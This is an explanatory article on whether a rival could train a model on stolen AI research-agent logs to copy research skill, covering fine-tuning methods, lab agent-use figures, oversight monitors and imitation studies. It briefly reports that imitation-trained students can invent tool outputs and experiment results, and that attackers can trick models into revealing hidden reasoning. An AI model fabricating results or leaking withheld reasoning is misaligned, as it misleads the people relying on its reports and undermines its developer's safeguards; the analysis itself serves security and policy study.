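# Fine-tuning on stolen AI research agent trajectories to copy research skill

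## What a research agent's log contains and how a model is trained on it

A research agent is a language model that works on a research task over many steps, using software tools to write code, run experiments and read the results. AI laboratories now use these agents for part of their own research, and every run leaves a log. The full record of one run, called a trajectory, contains the task, the model's reasoning, its actions and the output of its tools, in order.

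Suppose a rival company steals a laboratory's trajectories but not the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to any text. If it had the weights, it could run the laboratory's agent directly. Instead, it has a very large body of text and could try to copy the agent's research skill by training its own model on it. Whether this would work is an open question, because nobody has published an experiment on stolen laboratory logs. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who trained models on research runs they had recorded themselves, from tests of training with part of the record left out, and from the 2026 campaigns to collect the outputs of commercial models.

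Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often distil their own models, for instance to get a smaller one that costs less to run. Adversarial distillation is distillation without the permission of the teacher's developer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, states that the student's ability depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the trainer can obtain and how much computing power the trainer has. A rival that steals a store of logs has the outputs but still needs the computing power.

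### A short invented run

*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) describes a task as a written problem, a dataset, starter code with a working baseline, and an evaluation procedure that gives any submission a single score. In each round, the agent sees context (file contents, earlier tool output, feedback from the evaluator) and writes its reasoning and an action, which may edit a file, run a command or submit a solution. The environment consists of the task, data, code and scoring program. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, stores its work and feeds results back to it.

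In an invented example, an agent receives a script that trains a small language model and must get the validation loss (the error on text held back from training) below the baseline's 3.20. The agent reads the script and triples the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, because it looks low. The run collapses after 400 steps. The agent prints diagnostics, sees that the adjustments had been growing for a while before the collapse, and concludes that the rate rose too fast and the data are sound. It lengthens the warm-up, the opening stretch in which the rate climbs to its full value. The second run ends at a loss of 3.11, and the agent submits it.

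| Part of the log | Its source | What it could teach a student |
|---|---|---|
| The task: get below 3.20 | Whoever set the task | What kind of problem calls for the work that follows |
| Reasoning: the learning rate looks low | The agent | How to pick an experiment |
| First code edit and launch command | The agent | How to write code that runs in this environment |
| Failed run: collapse after 400 steps | The training script | What a failure of this kind looks like |
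| Diagnosis: rate too fast, data sound | The agent | How to interpret a bad result |
| Second edit: longer warm-up | The agent | How to turn a diagnosis into a repair |
| Better run: 3.11 | The training script | Little directly, but it tells the trainer that the run is worth copying |

A published paper or a finished code repository would contain the last two rows at most. Cai and colleagues train on trajectories because papers and repositories preserve outcomes but leave out the failed experiments, debugging and reasoning along the way.

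Research skill, as the table suggests, has three parts: carrying out experiments, choosing which to run, and judging what the results mean. A log covers them unevenly. Every edit and command is an example of carrying out an experiment, so a single long run may contain hundreds. Choices are rarer, and the log shows only the option the agent took. The invented run, for example, doesn't show whether a different first experiment would have reached 3.05. Judgement appears almost entirely in the reasoning text, and the log preserves it whether or not it was correct. The change from 3.20 to 3.11 might be partly due to chance, and if the agent didn't repeat the run to check, a student will learn not to repeat it either.

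### Supervised fine-tuning on the logs

The most direct way to use the logs is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model further so that it becomes more likely to produce the exact text of given examples. The rival would start from a model that can already write code and use tools.

It would first filter the runs, because a model trained on poor work learns to do poor work. Cai and colleagues got their best results by keeping only runs that beat the baseline. They also dropped any run longer than 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and about half of their recorded runs remained. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, trained a model on machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle and also removed parts of runs. They scored each submission from 0 to 1 by where it would rank on the contest's leaderboard and discarded any run whose best submission scored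 below 0.4. If the submissions after the best one were on average more than 5 per cent worse than it, they cut the run off shortly after the best submission. In a run with scores of 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the last two submissions average 0.55, about 21 per cent below 0.7, so the student would see little of what followed the second submission.

Both filters rely on a score that everyone accepts, such as the score a contest entry receives. Much of a laboratory's research has no such score, so a thief sorting through stolen logs would often have to guess which runs the laboratory considered good, or ask another model to grade them.

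Next, the trainer cuts the runs into examples, because a long run may not fit into the amount of text a model can process at once. In Du and colleagues' method, an example consists of the history up to some point, followed by an unbroken stretch of the actions and results that came next. If the harness had replaced older history with a summary to save space, the example includes the summary, as the agent's own context did at the time. They also extracted openings, from the start of the task to the first complete working solution, and used these as examples of how to begin.

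Then comes the training itself. The student reads an example, and the training program computes how probable the student found each thing that the teacher wrote. The formula that Cai and colleagues minimise is, for one trajectory,

L = −Σₜ log p(hₜ, aₜ | history before step t)

where hₜ is the teacher's reasoning at step t, aₜ is its action, and p is the probability that the student gives to exactly that text after reading everything that came before. The sum runs over all the steps. L is the loss, and a lower loss means a closer imitation.

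A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole step is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product, which equals the sum of the negative logarithms for each token. A token that the student predicts with certainty adds nothing to the loss. Suppose a step has only two tokens, and the student gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.25. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.693 + 1.386 = 2.079. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. If the student later gives the same two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the loss is 0.223 + 0.693 = 0.916.

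The loss includes only the tokens that the teacher wrote. Trainers mask the tool output, which means the student still reads it but its tokens are left out of the sum. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, states this rule explicitly, and Du and colleagues apply it too. Du and colleagues also mask the earlier history that an example inherits, so that when a long run is cut into many pieces, the same sentence isn't counted repeatedly. Without the mask, a line of tool output to which the student gave a probability of 0.01 per token would add 4.6 to the loss for every token and far outweigh the two tokens above.

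A more serious problem than the lopsided sum is that a student that has learned to predict tool output may make up the output instead of calling the tool. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that such a model fluently invents search results and confirmation screens while the loss keeps falling smoothly, so engineers see no sign of trouble. A research agent might similarly report a validation loss of 3.05 from an experiment it never ran.

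The mask has its own drawback, according to *ACC* (2026), a paper on training models to handle long texts. Because the student never has to predict a tool result, that result affects training only through what the agent wrote afterwards, and mostly through the next action. A measurement at step 3 that matters for a conclusion at step 40 gets little weight unless it also mattered at step 4. *ACC* makes this argument to motivate its own training method, but if it holds for research logs, the mask would mainly harm the student's ability to judge results, which requires combining evidence from many runs.

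Failed attempts pose a harder problem because the student could learn the mistake itself, such as tripling the learning rate in the run that collapsed. *FaithEyes* (2026), which trains models to work on images with tools, masks the mistaken first call in its two-call examples because a student might otherwise learn to make mistakes and then correct them. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly keeps wrong first answers as context but computes the loss only on the critique and the revision. Du and colleagues are more permissive and keep the exploration and recoveries that came before a run's best result.

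Their choice seems better for research. Tripling the learning rate turned out badly but was a reasonable guess, unlike a wrong answer to a question with a known solution. A student model that never trains on such guesses learns to choose experiments from a record in which every choice worked, which is unlike real research.

The formula has no term for whether an experiment succeeded. Success matters only when the logs are filtered before training. During training, the student gets credit for matching the teacher's text, so it gets none for an equally good experiment that the teacher didn't run. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their own method teaches "feedback-driven execution and refinement" and does not directly optimise exploration or novelty. Their claim concerns the first part of research skill more than the second. Imitation also gives the student little help once it strays from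 the paths in the logs, and it has many chances to stray in a long run.

### What reinforcement learning needs

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model attempts tasks itself, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely and those that led to bad scores less likely. The student can therefore discover that an experiment works even if no teacher tried it. Somebody has to supply the environments, the scoring and the compute. Du and colleagues, who used RL after SFT, had to turn old Kaggle contests into working tasks with hidden test answers, and even after automatic checks and repairs, a human review rejected 6 of 160 for faulty labels or scoring. Their rewards ran from −1.0, when the model's own mistake crashed an experiment, to 2.0 for a result worth a gold medal, with 0.2 added if the score had risen since the last valid submission or subtracted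 if it had fallen. They allowed each task up to 12 hours on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. A stolen log supplies almost none of this. It records scores only for experiments that the teacher ran, while RL requires a way to score new experiments that the student comes up with. A thief might rebuild some environments from the files and commands in the logs, but would lack the laboratory's datasets and code base unless it had stolen those too.

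The logs could still make RL more efficient. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that a model that has already had SFT solves more problems during RL, so it has more successes to learn from. A rival with its own RL environments and chips would get more out of stolen logs than a rival with neither.

### Training on a log and reading it

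A rival that wants only the laboratory's findings does not need to train a model. An engineer can read the invented run and learn in a minute that this model, at this learning rate, needs a longer warm-up. The engineer could also paste the log into the context of a model the rival already has and ask it for the findings. Real logs presumably contain far more valuable findings, including that some expensive idea does not work.

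A recipe applies to the problem it came from and loses value as models and methods change, while a student that had learned research skill could take on problems that appear nowhere in the logs. Experiments can separate the two gains by testing the student on tasks it did not train on. Du and colleagues removed every training contest that overlapped with their test, and Cai and colleagues checked that their task descriptions shared no eight-word sequence with those of two of their three benchmarks. The two gains are much harder to tell apart outside an experiment, because a thief would surely use the recipes as well as train on the logs, and the student may also memorize recipes during training. A rival's sudden progress after a theft would therefore not show that its agents had learned to do research.

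### What a paying customer sees

Anyone can collect some trajectories by paying to use the model, so the value of a stolen log depends on what else it contains. The main addition is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes to work through a task. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says that users normally see final responses, tool interactions and reasoning summaries, which are shortened accounts of the trace. It describes the exact traces as especially valuable training data because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

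Developers try to keep reasoning traces from customers. OpenAI's customers can request a summary but never the raw text, according to its developer guide. A program that has to pass the reasoning back to the model between calls gets an encrypted copy it cannot read. The service drops that copy if the customer switches to another model family or a less capable model partway through, which OpenAI describes as one of its safeguards against distillation. Anthropic omits the reasoning text by default on Claude 5 and later models and provides a summary on request. Even the short notes that Claude Fable 5.1 writes between tool calls, about its findings and next steps, are empty unless the customer changes a setting, according to Anthropic's Japanese-language guide to the model, *Claude Fable 5.1へのプロンプト*. Companies that offer reasoning models generally withhold the raw reasoning, according to the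 Frontier Model Forum, though CNAS adds that attackers can sometimes trick a model into revealing it.

A customer's copy of the invented run would contain both code edits, the collapse, the diagnostics and the final 3.11. The summary might mention that the agent adjusted the warm-up after the first run failed. It might well omit that the agent had considered the data a possible cause, and why it dropped that explanation. The copy would keep nearly everything about how the agent carried out the experiments, but could lose much of how it chose them and judged the results. Some of that reasoning can be inferred from the agent's actions. For example, printing those diagnostics implies that it considered the learning rate a possible cause.

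The tasks also differ. Customers must come up with their own problems and pay for their own experiments. A laboratory's internal logs contain the questions its researchers thought worth asking, the work done on them using private code, and results that may have taken more computing power than the rival owns.

CNAS treats industrial espionage and adversarial distillation as separate routes to a competitor's technology, but a rival that trained on stolen logs would be using both. The distillation methods CNAS describes all involve sending prompts to a working model, and the developer can look for those prompts in its traffic. Training on stolen logs requires no prompts to the developer's model, so the developer can only notice the theft itself.

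## The research-agent logs that Anthropic and OpenAI hold

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on how much of their research their agents do. The figures give a rough idea of how many logs the companies have, what kind of work the logs contain and how good that work is, although neither company was describing its logs.

### Anthropic's agents

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Mint's newspaper article on the figures, *AI's role in building AI surging?*, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If that number held day and night, the agents did the equivalent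 of 90,000 eight-hour workdays each day. Anthropic also analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If both figures cover the same agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. Du and colleagues trained MLExpert on 636 recorded runs followed by practice, so a thief with access to this platform would probably have enough training material.

The company's oversight of its agents shows that it keeps at least some records after a run ends. One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, about 50 of which reach a human. A thief who found only the flagged transcripts would have an unrepresentative sample, since the system selects them for suspicious behaviour, not good research.

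Most of the material would be about making models more capable. In a sample week in July, about 12 per cent of the computing power behind AI-driven research went to safety work. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic calls its safety figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served both purposes equally.

### The R&D Automation Index

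Anthropic uses a prototype called the R&D Automation Index to estimate how much of its research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. At AL0, AI has no part in the work. At AL3, it collaborates with people and may do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, work out what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution with nobody involved.

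Anthropic rated 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 and none at AL5 in August. The AL4 share had been less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work in August was at AL3 or AL4, including about two-thirds at AL3, where people still directed the AI closely.

A student model needs training examples in which the agent makes the decisions if it is to work alone, so AL4 logs would be more useful to a thief than AL3 logs. An AL4 log would contain one request followed by a long stretch in which the agent makes most of the decisions. In an AL3 log, a person makes many of those decisions and the agent carries them out.

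The 26 per cent figure may be too high. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal records that included Slack messages and other documents. A model might overrate the part that models played, and written records leave out whatever researchers settled by talking to each other. But if the same method produced both numbers, these errors are unlikely to explain the rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months.

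METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic's internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably explains most of the speed-up. These figures come from a summary by the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

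Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic believes that even the evidence in an outside report could help a rival. This is stronger evidence that a rival could learn from reading the logs than that it could benefit from training a model on them. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which suggests that a thief might also struggle to interpret the logs.

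### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works on clearly specified research tasks under human direction and can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than humans worked, so a store of OpenAI's logs would probably be weighted towards that summer. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, accounted for more than $600 of model use a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile accounted for more than $7,000.

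OpenAI also used another Epoch AI scheme to sort its coding agents' output by phase of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, and technical help and monitoring of runs had grown notably, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output. OpenAI's logs seem to have the same imbalance as the invented run in the previous section, with many examples of carrying out experiments and few of choosing them, but on a much larger scale.

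OpenAI then used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and those may well include some of the more open-ended research.

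These interventions create a problem for anyone training on the logs. Suppose that in the invented run a researcher had looked at the loss of 3.11 and typed, "This could be noise, repeat it three times," and the agent had repeated the run and reported an average. The training loss would normally leave out the researcher's message, so the student would learn to repeat an experiment when told to, but not to notice that the result could be noise. A rival whose own researchers were less skilled at steering agents would get worse results from the student than OpenAI got from the teacher, even if the student imitated the teacher perfectly.

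A trainer could get around this by deleting the researcher's message and keeping the repeated runs, so that the student learns to repeat an experiment unprompted. Or the trainer could include the researcher's words in the loss and train a second model to supervise the first. Training on the logs could then produce more skill than the agent had, because the logs would also contain expert corrections where the agent went wrong. The gain depends on what the interventions were. OpenAI doesn't describe them, and many may have been routine, such as granting access to a dataset.

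### Storage and reuse

OpenAI's sorting exercise is indirect evidence that it keeps its logs for months. OpenAI describes the Epoch AI scheme as recently published, but applied it to output from as far back as January. It could hardly have done that without keeping at least a sample of the January logs.

Anthropic has reused recorded internal research sessions to test how well Claude chooses the next step. Claude scored 51 per cent in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Logs cover this part of research skill thinly, but Anthropic found recorded sessions good enough to measure it. The result doesn't show that Anthropic trains Claude on its own research runs.

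OpenAI's success ratings would also be worth stealing. If they were stored with the logs, a thief would have much less sorting to do, at least for tasks with a clear outcome.

### Two research questions the agents could not answer

The companies' figures measure how much work agents do and how often they finish it, but not whether agents can do research with little human help. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. The agents therefore couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them on the web. The researchers who submitted the papers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and afterwards graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong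 accept).

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had a virtual machine, access to the open web, credits for renting GPUs and $3,000 to spend on model use. It could hand work to other copies of itself and ask AI reviewers for comments. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent five days, then extended the limit to six.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | How the characters that language models adopt are structured, and how to control them | How to detect that new data differ from what a model for tables can handle |
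| Early exploration | Planned 42 hours, settled on a method after 5 | Committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned |
| Model budget used | Just over a third | About 40 per cent |
| Authors' score | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and put together complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing in the TabPFN project, the agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The only technical obstacle the agents couldn't overcome was a bug in the harness, which the researchers patched. Nine of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

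The authors nevertheless rejected both papers without hesitation. David Africa, a co-author of the Personas paper, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand" and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. In the TabPFN project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, a co-author of the TabPFN paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

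Both authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents went wrong when they tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. They started with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection pushed them towards a weaker one. Criticism from their own reviewing tool didn't help much. Over some fifteen rounds, the tool never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

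Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the questions in their own way. Bias might explain a borderline rejection, but probably not scores of 1 and 2 for papers that the agents' own reviewing tool also rejected. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so neither the first harness nor Anthropic's model seems to be the cause. Both companies now have stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some newer ones.

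### What a student would copy

A student trained on such runs would copy these weaknesses too. The teacher wrote down its decision to stop exploring after five hours, so the student lowers its training loss by learning to make the same decision. The same is true when the teacher adds a caveat instead of running a needed experiment, or draws a sweeping conclusion from a handful of failed tests. A trainer skimming the logs might not notice, because the final papers look complete and cautious.

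Filtering the logs for good runs would help little, because an open-ended question has no baseline to beat. A thief could ask an AI reviewer to pick the good runs, but the two projects don't show whether that would work. The reviewing tool rejected everything it was given, all of which deserved rejection, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it can distinguish good work from bad or simply rejects everything. If it can distinguish them, a rival could use it to score its own agents in reinforcement learning, without any stolen logs.

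Splitting the runs into parts is more promising. A trainer could keep the part where the TabPFN agent repaired its machines and discard the part where it overgeneralised. The student would then learn the engineering, which the teacher did well, but would need another source for research judgement.

How much the missing judgement would hurt a rival depends on what kind of research makes AI models better. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended and how much is "hill-climbing", meaning repeated small improvements on an agreed metric. METR's estimate is some evidence that agents can speed up a laboratory a great deal when people choose the direction. If so, a rival would benefit from copying the engineering skill alone, because its own people could choose the direction.

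The laboratories' logs may also be better than those from this test. Kirgis and colleagues deliberately left the agents alone, while an OpenAI researcher who saw an agent drop a good idea after a tiny experiment could tell it to try again. Internal runs may also be better funded. In one day, a heavy user at OpenAI goes through more than twice the model budget that each of these agents had for the whole project. But a larger budget wouldn't necessarily have improved the two papers, since both agents left more than half of their budget unspent.

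### What the logs leave out

Much of what makes a laboratory's research succeed happens outside its agents' runs. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. At Anthropic, senior staff decide which problems are worth working on, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. An agent's log starts after somebody has judged the task worth the money, so a student model trained on the log sees the chosen problem but not the ones that senior researchers turned down, or their reasons.

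The log can also end before people have finished checking the agent's work. An agent might report an improvement on a small model, and a team might discover weeks later that the improvement disappears at full size. Unless someone links the two records, the run stays logged as a success. Human code review may come later too, and The Next Web reports that it has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. A reviewer who rejects an agent's code may record the reason in the code repository, so a thief who took only the agent logs wouldn't see it.

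Other parts of the logs make sense only inside one company. The agent in the invented run edited an ordinary training script, but in a real laboratory an agent would more likely call a private program that reserves chips, loads a private dataset and starts the job. The student would learn to call that program, which the rival doesn't have. The rival might recover some of the program's code, because files that agents read appear in the logs as tool output, but only the parts that some agent opened.

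This kind of material probably makes up a good part of OpenAI's logs, judging by its figures. Technical help and monitoring runs are among the uses that grew notably in 2026, and OpenAI's staff report that the agents excel at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure. At least one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers. General habits in those logs, such as reading the error message first and changing one thing at a time, should carry over to another company. Knowledge specific to OpenAI's cluster, such as which faulty service usually causes a certain error, would not, and a student model trained on it might look for that service on a cluster that doesn't have it.

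The choice of experiments in the logs also depends on how much computing power their owner has. Whether an experiment is worth running depends on how much of that power it needs and what else the same chips could be doing. A student model trained on logs from a laboratory with many chips might propose tests that a rival with fewer chips can't run, or skip the small preliminary tests that the rival needs. Settings that worked on a private dataset at a very large scale may also be wrong for the rival's data and smaller models.

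A thief with wider access could fill some of these gaps. Anthropic used Slack messages and other documents to rate its own research, so evidently much of the human side of the work is in writing. A rival that took those messages and the code repositories along with the logs could match many runs to the discussions that led to them and the verdicts that followed.

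## Imitation of ChatGPT in 2023 and of reasoning models in 2025

Even a complete log would be of little use to a rival if training on it taught the student only the teacher's writing style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models to imitate ChatGPT and got roughly this result.

The student models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. Most of the training data came from ChatGPT answers already posted online: about 50,000 conversations from a sharing website, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

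About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70 per cent of the students' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of exam questions, factual questions and short programming problems, the students did no better than before the training and sometimes did worse. Adding more ChatGPT data didn't help.

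The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA before fine-tuning also gave a list 13 per cent of the time, and the student trained on the most data did so 81 per cent of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same prompts again, it gave a list 83 per cent of the time. In one example, a student explained a reinforcement learning algorithm as confidently as ChatGPT and in the same layout, but the explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors.

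Narrower training worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter student's benchmark score from 20 to 27, closing almost two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT's 31. The same model's score fell from 20 to 15 when it was trained on the broad collection instead. Poor coverage of the tested skills doesn't fully explain the broad collection's weak results, since about 16 per cent of it concerned coding and the students still got no better at programming.

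Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the students' main weakness was the base model, the model before fine-tuning. In their view, a model gets most of its knowledge and ability from its original training, and a modest amount of fine-tuning only helps it use them. Fine-tuning can do harm when the teacher's answers depend on knowledge the student lacks, because it trains the student to guess. In the invented run, the teacher could diagnose the collapse because it had knowledge of how learning rates behave. A student without that knowledge would learn to state a diagnosis without being able to work it out.

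"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" also says that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the behaviour of the other's model. Its conclusion is therefore less reassuring for a laboratory whose rival has a strong model of its own.

### Adding long reasoning

The ChatGPT data contained answers but little of the working that might have led to them. By 2025 researchers could download models that wrote out thousands of tokens of reasoning, including checks, revisions and abandoned attempts. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 17,000 solutions to maths and coding problems from one of these models, DeepSeek-R1, and used them to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights.

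The student model's score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 16.7 to 56.7 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview, a commercial reasoning model, scored 44.6 per cent. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the student's score rose from 48.9 to 57.0 per cent, just below o1-preview's 59.1. Training only a small set of added weights, while leaving the original ones unchanged, gave similar results.

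Both the data and the base model had improved since 2023, so these gains alone don't show which improvement mattered. Li, Cao and colleagues also trained the same model on 4,600 short worked solutions, and its AIME score fell to 13.3. Training it instead on the same number of long traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, raised the score to 40.0. The short solutions came from a different source and may have been worse in other ways, but the result suggests that a good base model isn't enough if the data lack reasoning.

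The base model still limited how much a student gained from training. Li, Cao and colleagues took several untrained students, sampled many answers to each problem, and let a checker with access to the solution pick the best one. Training on long reasoning improved a student's results about as much as picking the best of 2 to 16 of its own answers. Llama-3.1-8B rarely solved olympiad problems even in eight tries, and it gained very little from training. Training seems mainly to have helped students reliably solve problems they could already solve occasionally.

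### Shuffled steps and wrong answers

To find out what the student was learning from, Li, Cao and colleagues damaged the 4,618 QwQ traces in different ways and trained a fresh copy of the student on each version. They used another model to split the reasoning into steps. When they deleted or rearranged those steps, they left the final written solution intact.

| Training data | Average on four maths benchmarks |
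|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces, undamaged | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Correct traces, 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Correct traces, all digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Correct traces, all steps in random order | 56.1 |
| Correct traces, all reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |
| Correct traces, all steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5 |

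The student learned almost as much from traces with wrong answers as from correct ones. Most of the 3.2-point difference comes from AIME, where the gap is three problems out of thirty. Shuffling the steps did far more damage and lowered the score on all four benchmarks. The training data still contained every correct step, but the student gained nothing overall. It learned to write phrases that signal reconsidering, but over 92 per cent of its answers opened with a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

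The content of individual steps matters more than Li, Cao and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content hardly does, but the student became useless when every digit was random. Traces with wrong answers also contain plenty of good content, since a solution can go wrong in a few places while many of its steps are correct and reusable (*Shape of Thought*, 2025).

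A larger test got the same result about wrong answers. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had a small Qwen3 model attempt 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. They trained several students, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, on one set or the other. Students trained only on wrong traces were 97.7 per cent as accurate as those trained only on correct ones. They also improved on the problems whose wrong answers they had trained on. The wrong traces probably came more often from hard problems, which may have partly made up for the errors in them.

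Yu and colleagues also found that a student could learn nearly as much from problems it already solved at least seven times out of eight. New answers can't explain much of that gain, and they suggest that the student instead learns how to organise knowledge it already has. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) calls such training failed imitation, because the effort that students put into a problem matches human response times less well after training than before. But a model can solve more problems without distributing its effort as people do, so this is weak evidence against the gains in accuracy.

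Factual errors in stolen research logs may not matter much. A student model could still learn how to run and check an experiment from a log in which the agent misreads one number. But the steps must stay in order. Du and colleagues preserve the order by cutting a long run into stretches that keep their history. A thief who obtained scattered pieces of runs, or couldn't tell which of thousands of simultaneous agents wrote which piece, might end up with something like the shuffled traces.

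Poor research judgement is often a flaw in the sequence of steps. When the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on ideas too soon, each step could be correct while the sequence was still bad research. If student models learn sequences more readily than facts, they will pick up such habits more readily than wrong numbers.

Long traces also affect the choice of training loss. Yu and colleagues compared the usual loss, the sum of −log p over the teacher's tokens, with a newer one that sums −p. For the same token, the usual loss produces an adjustment 1/p times as large, which is a hundred times as large if the student gives the token a probability of 0.01 and twice as large at 0.5. The newer loss did better on short, predictable solutions. It did much worse on traces averaging about 9,000 tokens, which contain many unexpected changes of direction, and two of the students produced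 rambling outputs that averaged more than 20,000 tokens. Research logs are even longer and also change direction often, so the usual loss would probably work better for them.

### How large the student must be

Small student models may be unable to use long reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on long and on short solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems. The long solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview and the short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size. The table gives the average score on five maths benchmarks for the six students from the Qwen2.5 family.

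| Student's weights | Trained on long reasoning | Trained on short reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion weights learned better from short reasoning, while those with 7 billion or more learned better from long reasoning. The four Llama students showed the same shift in the same size range. The effect of size may partly reflect prior knowledge, since a 1.5-billion-weight model specialised in maths lost much less from long reasoning than a general model of the same size. Small students also did better when Li, Yue and colleagues mixed one part long reasoning with four parts short. With this mix, the 3-billion-weight student scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone.

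Later papers generally agree on the direction of the effect. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites work in which small student models got sharply worse after training on even a small amount of long reasoning. *MI-Distillation* (2026) finds that training on long reasoning causes larger and more concentrated changes to a student's weights than training on short reasoning, and that the difference grows with the student's capacity.

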